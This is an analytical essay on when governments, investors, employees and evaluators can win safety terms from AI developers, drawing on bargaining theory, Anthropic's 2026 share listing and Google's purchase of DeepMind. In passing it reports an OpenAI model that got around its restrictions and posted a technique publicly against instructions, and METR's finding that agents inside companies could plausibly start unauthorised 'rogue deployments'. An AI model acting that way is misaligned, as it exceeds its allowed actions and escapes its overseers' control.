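# When outsiders can win safety terms from AI developers: bargaining before and after release and training decisions

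## The parties, the terms and the decisions that cannot be undone

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments, customers, employees and others try to get safety terms from them. These are conditions a developer accepts for the sake of safety, such as a test before launch, a delay or a limit on who may use a model. Laws impose some of these terms and the rest are negotiated, with results that depend partly on when a party asks. A government that wants a model tested is in a very different position during training than after thousands of firms have built the model into their products or anyone can download it.

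The best time for an outsider to ask for a safety term depends on leverage and on the window. Leverage is the ability to make refusing worse for the developer than agreeing. The window is the period in which an outsider can still affect a decision, before the developer makes it or before undoing it becomes impractical. An irreversible decision, which is one that nobody can undo or that is so hard to undo that nobody expects it to happen, closes the window permanently.

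### Who asks, and what they can withhold

Governments have more ways to influence developers than other outsiders do. They can pass laws, order a product off the market or refuse to buy it. They can also offer developers something in return. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, suggested that companies might tell governments more about their internal systems in exchange for energy supplies and help with security.

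A regulator's power is narrower, and sometimes it can be used only briefly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, says on its cover page that no shares may be sold until the registration takes effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a say over that date, so for a few weeks it could hold up the largest share offering on record. But the Commission reviews what a company tells investors, not whether a model is safe.

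Investors can withhold the next round of money, but once they have paid, they have only the votes they bargained for, if any. Amazon and Google each held stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Yet both receive non-voting shares, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees can withhold their labour. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million of yearly revenue per employee, so losing even a small team could hurt the company.

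Large customers can take their business elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprises that pay by use, and that many contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would no longer rely on one AI provider (Fortune, 2026). Customers can use their freedom to leave to seek reliability or a lower price just as easily as safeguards, so it is not obvious that they will use it for safety.

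Evaluators, the outside specialists who test models for dangerous abilities, have the least to withhold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Under the rules in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any of the four companies could drop out silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. METR explained that it depends on good relations with the companies to do its work. It also refrained from making some unflattering claims that it thought neither solid enough nor relevant enough to press.

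Rival developers can offer their own restraint, which no government or evaluator can offer directly. A company that fears losing ground may slow down if its competitors do. On thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work within the company with almost as much access as an employee) whatever its rivals do, but it will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

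### What they ask for

The developers' published policies give a fair sample of the possible terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine specified when or how often the company would test its models, typically before launch, during training and after launch. Eleven covered protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine set conditions for holding back a launch, and eight set conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, committed to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not mitigate the risk.

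These were promises companies made about their own conduct, and all twelve policies allowed for later revision. An outsider who wants the right to stop a training run is asking for much more, because the developer could not overrule the outsider's decision.

### The developer's decisions in order

The sequence starts with buying compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Published totals for the company's compute commitments differ because they count different things. Kahn gives at least $475 billion for cloud contracts alone. The amended filing of November 2026 lists about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases combined, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's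 IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report, which estimated that about 80% of a planned $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

Cancelling would therefore save the company little, and its shareholders and lenders would bear the loss. The purchase also creates pressure later. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. But the purchase does not tie the company to any particular model. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool for training, research and customer service, so an outsider can still influence how the company uses the chips after paying for them.

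The pretraining run comes next. It is the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a large model, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. A developer that stops partway loses time and the computing already used, though it can save the unfinished model and resume. Tom's Hardware estimated that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026.

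A footnote in METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes training as "much less reversible" than internal use or public release. After training, a company can end the risks of use by no longer using the model, but the weights still exist and someone may steal them. Deleting the weights would remove that danger, but the developer would lose its whole investment. If the developer keeps them, the public bears the risk of theft.

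Internal deployment follows, often months before any customer sees the model. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. This step is the easiest to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods after the model got around restrictions on what it could do. The company restored limited access once it had added new safeguards. The developer loses work during such a pause, and loses more as it comes to depend on the model. A pause also leaves in place whatever code and research the model has already produced.

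In a hosted release, customers use the model through the developer's servers, and the developer keeps the weights. Withdrawal is technically simple because the developer can switch the model off or restrict who may use it. The developer also faces no major legal obstacle, since customers have bought a service and own no copy of the model.

Withdrawing a model is expensive in practice. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. Its purchase and lease commitments for the following year, nearly all of them for compute, averaged about $191 million a day, and it would still owe most of that while a model was offline. Suspending one model would cost Anthropic only part of its revenue, because some customers would move to its other models. The company could also afford to wait, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments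 at the end of September, enough to cover those commitments for nearly two years. Customers would be harder to replace than cash, because a firm whose product stops working when the model is withdrawn bears part of the cost and has every reason to switch to a competitor and stay there.

Withdrawing a model also does not undo what has already happened. If someone has used it to break into a network, switching off the server will not bring back the stolen files. A developer also cannot make people forget what they have learned. The unreleased OpenAI model mentioned above once posted a new training technique to a public code repository, against its instructions. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other participants in the same programming contest had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one from a rival company's model. That leak was harmless, but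 a method for making a weapon would spread in the same way.

An open-weight release cannot be withdrawn. The developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, and people can then run and modify copies on their own machines. The developer can take down its download page and release a safer successor, but it cannot retrieve the copies. The public bears any later harm. A theft of weights has much the same result, although the developer did not choose it and fewer people may have copies.

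Corporate steps, such as a sale or a stock listing, can come at any point in this sequence, and they determine who will make the other decisions. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and sold about 980 million of them for $81.3 billion. Buying those shares back at that day's opening price would have cost about $109 billion, and few of the new owners would have had to sell.

Anthropic's listing also fixed the distribution of power. A trust with no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the general vote. The Tech Portal notes that public shareholders can outvote neither. An investor who wanted a safety committee with real powers had to ask before the listing. Investors in OpenAI still had time to ask, because it had put off its own listing beyond 2026. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive,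 Dario Amodei, promised to take as long over training and deployment as safety required. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The voting structure protects that promise from impatient shareholders, but it also leaves shareholders without the votes to enforce it.

A developer's later decisions are thus not always harder to undo than its earlier ones. The table ranks the decisions roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

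| Decision | Who pays for a reversal | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer, in lost work | Code and research the model has produced |
| Hosted release | The developer, in revenue; customers, in disruption | Harm already done, knowledge already spread |
| Pretraining run | The developer, in compute and time | Weights open to theft, unless the developer deletes them |
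| Buying compute | The developer, its shareholders and lenders | Bills that fall due regardless of use |
| Sale or stock listing | Whoever buys the company or its shares back | Decisions the new owners or directors have taken |
| Open-weight release | Nobody can reverse it | Copies beyond anyone's control |

### Whether release comes too late

Much of the effort to obtain safety terms has focused on the moment before public release. METR argued in 2025 that this is too late for the main checkpoint. Testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which are dangerous mainly after they are sold, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research. A test after months of internal use cannot prevent harm during those months.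 METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast them before training.

Stix and colleagues added that developers may have incentives to keep their most capable models private. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer as a worker than as a product, and keeping it private also prevents competitors from examining it. The most capable systems might then stay internal for longer, perhaps permanently, and a safety check at release would not apply to a model that is never released. Safeguards are often weaker internally too. Companies use "helpful-only" versions of their models for research, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that they had little public evidence about internal practice, and they based their forecast that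 companies would hold models back on incentives.

Developers have since supplied some evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. The long-running model that OpenAI paused is an example of trouble before release. It fits METR's diagnosis better than METR's remedy, because the company's existing tests had missed the behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model. OpenAI concluded that it should begin with limited, monitored use and keep the ability to pause. An outsider following that logic would ask for both an earlier test and a view of the monitoring.

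The case for using release as the checkpoint is that outsiders can see a released model more easily than one used only inside a company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) favours more attention to internal use but explains why it is hard to oversee. When a company launches a model, users report problems, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Internal use produces no such signals. A regulator may not know that a model exists or what it can do, so "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". A launch also has a date, whereas a company can retrain and reconnect an internal system continuously, with no obvious moment for anyone to step in.

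The law only partly solves that circular problem. Kwon and Casper examined four frameworks as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use and call for quarterly summaries of it, but neither defines the trigger word "extensively" or provides for independent verification. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, while a proposed US federal law would allow enforcement only after external release.

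METR called testing before launch "likely a necessary measure" and never proposed giving it up, so the disagreement is mostly about where outsiders should use their limited leverage. METR's early 2026 assessment showed that outsiders can examine systems inside AI companies without waiting for a launch. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and METR scheduled the assessment by date rather than around any release. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them robust against serious efforts to shut them down. Outsiders could not have learned this from a product launch, but METR's access depended on the companies' consent, and each company was free to withdraw.

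## How deadlines, commitments and sunk costs change bargaining power

An evaluator that depends on a developer's consent, as METR does, is in a weak position. Bargaining theory helps explain why, and what would strengthen that position. Most of the theory is about two parties dividing a sum of money, which is much simpler than negotiating over safety tests. But a developer can roughly estimate how much revenue or staff time it would lose by accepting most safety terms, and compare that with what it would lose by refusing.

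### What each side has without a deal

In the early 1950s the mathematician John Nash built a theory of bargaining around the disagreement payoff, which is what each side has while no agreement exists. In its simplest version, each side ends up with its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the two gain by agreeing. If an outsider can make deadlock $200 million worse for a developer at no cost to itself, the gain from agreeing grows by $200 million. The two sides split that increase, so the developer ends up $100 million worse off and the outsider $100 million better off. If the deadlock costs the outsider $200 million as well, the two effects cancel and the outsider gains nothing.

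An outsider has no leverage if the rules let the developer launch its model during the talks, because deadlock then costs the developer nothing. Requiring the developer to wait for approval gives the outsider leverage, since every week without a deal costs the developer money.

An outside option, by contrast, is the best alternative a party can turn to if it leaves the talks for good. Under the outside option principle, this alternative affects the bargain only if it is better than what the party would get by staying. Suppose a developer expects to keep 40% of what is at stake in talks with one government, and could get 30% by moving its business to another country. Its threat to leave is not credible, because it would do worse by leaving. If the other country offered 50%, the first government would have to match that offer but would have no reason to exceed it. In a 1989 laboratory experiment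 by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, the principle fitted the subjects' bargains better than the rival idea that the parties first take the value of their alternatives and then split the rest.

### Patience

Nash's theory doesn't explain why one side might get more than half of the gain. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, offered an explanation based on what each side loses by waiting. Two players take turns proposing how to divide something of value. If one refuses a proposal, that player makes the next one a round later. Delay makes a deal worth less to both players, but not equally. Each player's patience is a number between 0 and 1. For a player with a patience of 0.98, a deal in the next round is worth 98% of the same deal today.

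Let the outsider propose first, with patience d1, and let the developer's patience be d2. Call the outsider's share x whenever it proposes, and the developer's share y whenever the developer proposes. The developer will accept d2·y now, since that is worth as much to it as y one round later. This leaves the outsider with x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1·x. Solving the two equations gives the outsider's share:

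x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

An outsider with patience of 0.98 who makes the first proposal to a developer with patience of 0.90 gets 0.10 divided by 0.118, or about 85% of what is at stake. If the two values were swapped, the outsider would get about 17%. Who proposes first makes little difference in the original example, since the outsider would still get about 83% if the developer went first. But if both had patience of 0.98, the outsider's share would fall to about half.

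A developer with plenty of cash, such as Anthropic, could wait out a long dispute, but one with little money and a competitor about to launch could not. Among outsiders, a regulator with permanent staff can wait for years, but a minister facing an election or an employee whose visa depends on the job cannot.

The 85% is not a forecast, because the answer depends heavily on what kind of cost delay imposes. Rubinstein also solved a version of the game in which each round costs each player a fixed sum instead of a percentage. In that version, the player who proposes first takes everything if it has the lower cost. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to what one round costs the other player. A tiny difference in costs can therefore decide nearly the whole outcome.

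People also do not bargain quite as the theory assumes. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that in a game between players with unequal patience, rational calculation, fairness and learning all affected the results. It could explain how far the players deviated from the theory only by allowing for a bias against inequitable offers. An outsider who could claim 85% in theory might therefore do better to ask for less.

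Fong's *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* uses data from millions of eBay negotiations to measure what happens when one side is slow to reply. Whichever side was slow, the other became less likely to make a counteroffer. But a slow buyer also made the seller more likely to accept the buyer's offer, while a slow seller made the negotiation more likely to fail. Bargaining on eBay is very different from a dispute over testing an AI model, but the result is a reason to doubt that stalling always helps the side that does it.

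### Deadlines

Rubinstein's players settle in the first round, because each can work out what would happen later. Real negotiators often settle just before time runs out, which economists call the deadline effect. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker documented it in 1988. They had anonymous pairs bargain by computer, for a fixed number of minutes, over lottery tickets that gave each player a chance of a cash prize. A large share of the agreements came in the last seconds, and this clustering varied less than other features of the results when the experimenters changed the conditions. The same thing happens in court, where 70% of all the cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day itself.

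Optimism may explain why negotiators often wait until the last moment to agree. In *Optimism deadline effect and stochastic deadlines*, Muhamet Yildiz models two sides that both overrate their future bargaining power. Each expects to do better by waiting, so they delay agreement until the deadline. This effect disappears in his model if nobody knows when the deadline will fall and the two sides can make offers very frequently. Another possible explanation is that one side knows something the other does not. In models of this kind, when missing the deadline has worse consequences, the sides reach more agreements overall and a larger proportion of them at the last moment.

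Yildiz's condition matters for AI because developers control most of their own dates. An outsider may not know when a training run will finish, and a company can bring a launch forward or put it off. Statutory deadlines are much firmer, so on Yildiz's account last-minute agreements should be more common before them than before launches.

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), by Alice Stuhlmacher and two colleagues, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that negotiators under high time pressure made more concessions and were more likely to agree. The effect on their strategy was stronger in simple negotiations than in complex ones, and weaker against an inflexible opponent. Negotiations over AI safety are complex, and some developers are inflexible, so the average result may not apply to them.

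An experiment with 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey found the opposite. Each pair had to divide a salary budget, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The experimenters gave the students reasons to disagree about what was fair, because past practice favoured giving two thirds to whoever had done better in a quiz, but an equal split was an obvious alternative. The share of pairs that failed to agree was 4.5% with ten minutes to bargain, 31.4% with 90 seconds and 38.1% with 45 seconds. Even the short deadlines left time for several offers, so typing speed doesn't explain the failures. Time pressure increased disagreement most among pairs whose first proposals were far apart. Pairs that did agree reached similar terms whatever the deadline, though equal splits were less common when time was shorter.

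So a short deadline seems most useful when the two sides are already close. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, reached a related conclusion in theory. In their model, delay harms the parties but also pushes them to reveal what they know. With a deadline, the parties may stall, conceding only at the end, or they may reach a deadlock in which concessions stop for good. Extending the deadline helps if they are deadlocked, but if they are stalling it only prolongs the wait. When the initial conflict is moderate, the best deadline is finite but not immediate.

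The timing of a deadline matters in safety testing because the developer usually knows more about its model than the outsider does. A regulator that sets the deadline too early may get an agreement without learning what it needed to know. It is hard to tell a company that is stalling from one that has stopped making concessions altogether, since they look the same for most of the talks.

#### Revealing a deadline

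Negotiators often hide their deadlines for fear of looking weak. Moore (2004) argued in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* that this secrecy is a mistake. A final deadline ends the negotiation for both sides. If one party must leave on Friday, the other also has only until Friday, but it will not hurry unless it knows about the deadline. A cost of time, such as a daily legal bill, falls on one party alone. A party with high daily costs may have good reason to keep quiet about them.

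*Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* describes an experiment that varied negotiators' time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives were. Negotiators did better when they revealed a final deadline, whether their alternatives were strong or weak. Francesca Gino and Moore reported the same finding in a 2008 paper, apparently based on the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

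It would also be unwise to rely on the 2008 deadline study without a replication. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in their joint papers, Moore states that Gino ran the study and collected and analysed its data. Other researchers have alleged data fabrication in several of Gino's other papers, which she denies. This does not show that anything is wrong with the deadline study, and the argument that a final deadline binds both sides does not depend on it.

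A shared deadline favors the side that would lose less if it passed without a deal. *Tik tok tactics*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, gives Brexit as an example. Britain and the European Union faced the same date, but failure threatened Britain with greater damage, which gave the EU more bargaining power. An evaluator whose access to a model ends on Friday is in Britain's position if the developer can launch on Monday without a completed test. Revealing the date would put no pressure on the developer, which would lose nothing by letting it pass.

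### Tying one's own hands

A party can also gain power by limiting its own freedom. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument in a 1956 essay and in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He used "commitment" to mean a step that penalizes a party for going back on what it has said, or makes going back impossible. A minister who tells a company that its model must pass a test can change her mind next week, so the company will lobby her to do so. If parliament has written the test into law, she cannot waive it, and lobbying her is pointless. This works only if the company knows about the commitment before it makes one of its own.

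Developers can use the same tactic. A company might announce a launch date and sign contracts that penalise late delivery to make its refusal to delay more believable. This can backfire if an outsider can actually block the launch, because the penalties increase what the company would give up to avoid a block.

Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 how commitments can cause bargaining to break down even when both sides are rational. In his theory, each side tries to commit itself to a demand but can't be sure the commitment will hold. Suppose the demands are incompatible and each commitment independently has an even chance of holding. A quarter of the time both will hold, and the parties will miss a deal that would have helped them both. Each side may still be right to try, because it gets what it demanded if only its own commitment holds.

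Some commitments are promises about future conduct, such as a pledge to test every model before launch. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such pledges in a race between developers. In each round, a developer either works safely, which costs more and takes longer, or cuts corners. The winner takes a large prize, but a developer that cut corners may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

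If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the model divides the race into three zones by the chance of disaster. Above about 78%, developers choose to work safely without outside pressure. Between about 33% and 78%, they cut corners, although they would do better as a group by working safely. Below 33%, cutting corners is best for everyone in the model, because the extra speed outweighs the occasional disaster. That 33% threshold is much too high for a technology that can hurt bystanders, because a disaster in the model destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk. If the public bore some of the harm, safe work would be the better choice at a much lower chance of disaster.

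In this setting, Han and colleagues let developers sign a mutual pledge to work safely, which takes effect only if both sign. A signatory that breaks the pledge is sanctioned in a way that slows it down, but a developer that refuses to sign is not. This worked better than punishing every developer that took risks, because it discouraged corner-cutting in the middle zone but not where the model counts it as useful. The result depends on someone being able to detect a broken promise and willing to punish it. Many AI pledges have no such sanction. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause and did not have to pay anyone.

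### Who has already paid

A large investment that is worth little without a deal also weakens the investor's bargaining position, because the other party can then demand better terms. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analysed this problem, known as hold-up, in 1978. The standard example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors under an exclusive contract. On the usual account, Fisher Body took advantage of an unexpected rise in demand to charge more, and General Motors bought the company in 1926. Ronald Coase disputed that history, but the argument about hold-up does not depend on it.

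An investor's exposure depends on what else it could do with the asset. A developer can use general-purpose chips for many models and sell spare capacity to others, so a dispute over one model does not make the chips worthless. A finished model is more specialised. If a government can keep it off the market, the developer may recover very little of what it spent on training, and it will concede a lot to be allowed to sell.

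Economists usually treat hold-up as a problem because companies that expect it invest less. A developer that fears surprise demands after training may train a smaller model or build in another country. People who think a particular kind of model is too dangerous to build may welcome a smaller model, but they are unlikely to welcome a move abroad. A government that wants both the investment and the safeguards would do better to announce its terms in advance, even though it could win more concessions by waiting until after training.

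In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies, Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain." A country with minerals but no mine needs a foreign company's money and skill, so it offers generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it. The government no longer needs the company as much and demands higher taxes or a share of ownership. Such agreements erode because one side already has what it wanted.

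In Vernon's cases, as in hold-up, the investor was left exposed. But in a negotiation over AI safety, the outsider has often delivered first. An investor provides money, or a government provides a permit and a grid connection, in return for the developer's promise of safeguards. Once the developer has built a model that earns enough to pay its bills, it no longer needs their help, but the safeguards are still a cost.

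The same training run can weaken a developer's position with a regulator whose approval it still needs to sell the model, and strengthen its position with investors who have already paid for the run. Each party's leverage depends on how much the developer still needs from it. Outsiders therefore often prefer to deliver in stages, as when an investor pays in instalments or a government renews a licence every year, so that they still have something to withhold.

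### Acting before the facts are known

Outsiders have the most leverage before an irreversible decision, but that is also when they know least about its consequences. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the philosopher David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Han and colleagues call it a double bind because nobody can predict a technology's effects until it is in use, and by then it is difficult or impossible to control. A regulator that acts before training has to guess what the model will be able to do. It could learn much more by waiting until thousands of businesses rely on the model, but it could then change much less.

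In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why it can be better to postpone an irreversible step, using the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. Someone who preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, but development can't be undone. If there is something to learn in the meantime, being able to choose later has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

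An invented example shows how valuable waiting can be. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring society $100 million in benefits, with a 30% chance of also causing $300 million in harm. The expected gain from publishing now is $100 million minus $90 million, or $10 million, so publication passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the developer instead waited three months, the benefits would fall to $90 million, but testing would reveal for certain whether the model is harmful. The developer would then publish only in the 70% of cases where the model is safe, for an expected gain of $63 million, which is $53 million more than from publishing now.

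All of that value comes from the test. If nobody learned anything in the three months, the expected gain would fall from $10 million to zero. The gain would also be small if the developer could recall the weights at the first sign of trouble. A delay is therefore most worth bargaining for when the next step is irreversible and someone has the access and skill to learn something before it happens.

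This also suggests a partial way around Collingridge's problem. Even without knowing which danger the model will present, an outsider can use its early leverage to win a right to test or to pause, and decide later how to use that right. But the right has to remain in force as the developer comes to need the outsider less, which is the difficulty Vernon described.

### A worked example

The next example, also invented, assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 50% chance of losing $200 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million. It also assumes that accepting the outsider's terms removes the threat completely.

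A developer is about to launch a model, and each week of delay would cost it $100 million. If it refuses an outsider's terms, there is a 50% chance that the outsider will delay the launch by four weeks. The expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 4 × $100 million, or $200 million, so the developer will accept terms that cost it up to that amount.

Now suppose the developer has already launched the model on its own servers. Customers are paying for it, so each week offline costs more, say $150 million. But the outsider could suspend the service for only three weeks, and the chance that it would do so is 0.2, since the customers would object too. The developer's expected loss is $90 million. The outsider's leverage has fallen by more than half, even though each week offline costs the developer 50% more.

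| Stage | Cost of a week's delay | Delay the outsider could impose | Probability | Highest cost the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | $100 million | Four weeks | 0.5 | $200 million |
| Hosted model, after launch | $150 million | Three weeks | 0.2 | $90 million |
| Weights already published | None | None | 0 | Nothing |

Once the developer has published the weights, threatening to stop that release gives an outsider no bargaining power. The outsider may still be able to fine the company or delay its next model, but these are separate threats with their own costs and probabilities.

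The figures in the last column are upper limits, and how close the outsider gets to them depends on each side's patience and alternatives. They measure the cost to the developer, not the benefit to the public. A test that costs $5 million might prevent more harm than a month's delay that costs $400 million, so an outsider with modest leverage can still do well by choosing its terms carefully.

The weekly cost is hard to estimate because it depends on what competitors do. Qi (2026) modelled two companies deciding when to release in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint marked as preliminary. An AI model improves with time, but the company that releases first takes the larger share of the market. Each company fears the other will go first, so both release sooner than a company without competitors would. Suppose the first to release gets 60% of the market and the second gets 40%.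 A company that lost its lead because of a short delay would lose a third of its sales, while the same delay imposed on both companies would leave their shares unchanged. A threat to delay one developer is therefore stronger than a threat to delay all of them. But a developer will accept a delay more readily if its competitors must accept it too, which fits Anthropic's position that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

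Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period would make released models worse. Because a company would have to freeze its model when the wait began, Qi expects it to submit a less finished model earlier to avoid losing its place. This does not seem to follow from the preprint's own assumptions. A wait of the same length for both companies reduces all their possible profits by the same proportion, so neither has a reason to submit sooner. They should submit when they would otherwise have released, and the public should get the same models later. The preprint also assumes that better models are always safer, which is doubtful when the danger comes from what a model is able to do. Its case for requiring a minimum standard instead of a fixed wait is more persuasive and consistent with Arrow and Fisher's point that time is valuable only if someone uses it to learn.

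### When the outsider would carry out the threat

The probabilities in the example are the developer's estimates, which should depend partly on what a block would cost the outsider. Suppose a government values the harm that four weeks of testing would prevent at $120 million, but a block would cost it $40 million a week in legal expenses, lost tax and lost use of the model. A four-week block would cost $160 million, so if the developer refused, the government would do better to back down. A developer that knew this would put the probability close to zero instead of 0.5, and would concede almost nothing. If the block cost only $20 million a week, the total would be $80 million and the threat would be believable.

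The government is likely to have more to lose from suspending the model after launch, because hospitals, banks and its own departments may be using it by then, and a suspension would disrupt them. This is one reason the probability is lower in the hosted case, even if the government's legal powers are the same.

A government that expects to deal with many developers has a further reason to carry out its threat to block. If backing down now would cost it $60 million in weaker terms later, the block is worth $180 million in total and costs $160 million, so the threat becomes believable again. An employee who threatens to resign doesn't have this reason, because they can resign from the same job only once. Groups of employees may be in a better position if others are watching and might follow them.

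The government could also make a smaller threat. Schelling pointed out that a party can break a large threat into a series of smaller ones, each of which it would be willing to carry out. The first week of testing may find the most obvious problems and prevent $60 million of harm, at a cost of $40 million. A developer might doubt that the government would block its model for four weeks, but have good reason to believe that it would block the model for one week and then decide about the second. The government would win less with the smaller threat, since even a certain one-week delay would cost the developer only $100 million.

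A law that required the block whenever a developer refused the terms would raise the probability of a block to nearly 1, and the developer would then accept terms costing up to $400 million. But the government would have to carry out the block even when it did more harm than good. Without such a law, the government has to keep the cost of its terms below the developer's expected loss from a block. At a probability of 0.5, that loss is $200 million, so a developer would refuse terms that cost it $250 million and risk the block. The government would then have to choose between carrying out a damaging block and publicly backing down.

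## Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2014 to 2021

People who sell a company have the most say over its future just before they sign. The founders of DeepMind, an AI company set up in London in 2010, asked for safety terms at that point. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and they did not want the buyer alone to decide how to use it. Google bought the company in January 2014 and accepted some of their terms. The founders then spent years seeking legal independence within Google, but the effort failed in 2021. Although they ran the laboratory throughout, they negotiated as outsiders because Google had the final say.

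### What Google agreed to

The Information first reported the safety terms in January 2014, citing two unnamed people familiar with the deal. It said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. It put the price at more than $500 million, and other reports ranged from $400 million to $650 million. Hustad's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* put the money Google had to spare at $56.5 billion, so the purchase took about 1% of it.

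DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, soon spoke about the terms. Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet* described the ethics committee as a condition of the deal and reported that Hassabis told an audience he would not allow military use of DeepMind's technology, which he presented as his own decision. A decade later, TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* described it as a pledge he had extracted from Google that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes.

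The evidence for the most far-reaching term comes from a single unnamed source. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale. According to 9to5Google's summary of the story, the agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind created. Futurism's summary added that Hassabis and his original team controlled the board. If that is accurate, the founders had won a veto over AGI, the technology they cared about most.

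The founders were in a strong position to ask for ethics terms. DeepMind could have stayed independent, though without Google's money and computing power. Facebook had also been interested in buying it, and The Information reported in its headline that Google had beaten Facebook. Facebook had reportedly ended its own talks in 2013, so it may no longer have been bidding when the founders settled the ethics terms. Even so, Google had to consider that if it refused, a group of unusually good researchers might go to a competitor, then or later.

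But a buyer that wanted DeepMind's researchers could accept these terms and give up almost no revenue for years. An ethics board costs very little to run, AGI did not exist, and DeepMind was not selling anything to armed forces. The founders' success in 2014 therefore shows only that Google would rather accept these terms than risk losing the deal, not that it would have accepted terms that limited its business straight away.

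### What became of the ethics board

Hassabis confirmed little about the ethics board beyond its existence. In 2014 he was setting it up inside Google to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI, according to a profile quoted by 9to5Google. Asked later why Google had not named the members, he said that it was "very early days" and that he wanted a calm debate first. In January 2016, at a press conference about DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, he told The Guardian that "we have convened our ethics board" and that its discussions were confidential.

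Another profile from 2016, quoted by pbokelly (2016) in *How Google plans to solve artificial intelligence*, gives the only description of the board's members. It says they were philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, whose names Hassabis expected to disclose "shortly". He was also trying to organise a similar board outside Google, shared among several computing companies. Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to name the members, describe their discussions or even confirm that they had officially met. Hassabis's word "convened" could mean either that he had appointed the members or that they had met.

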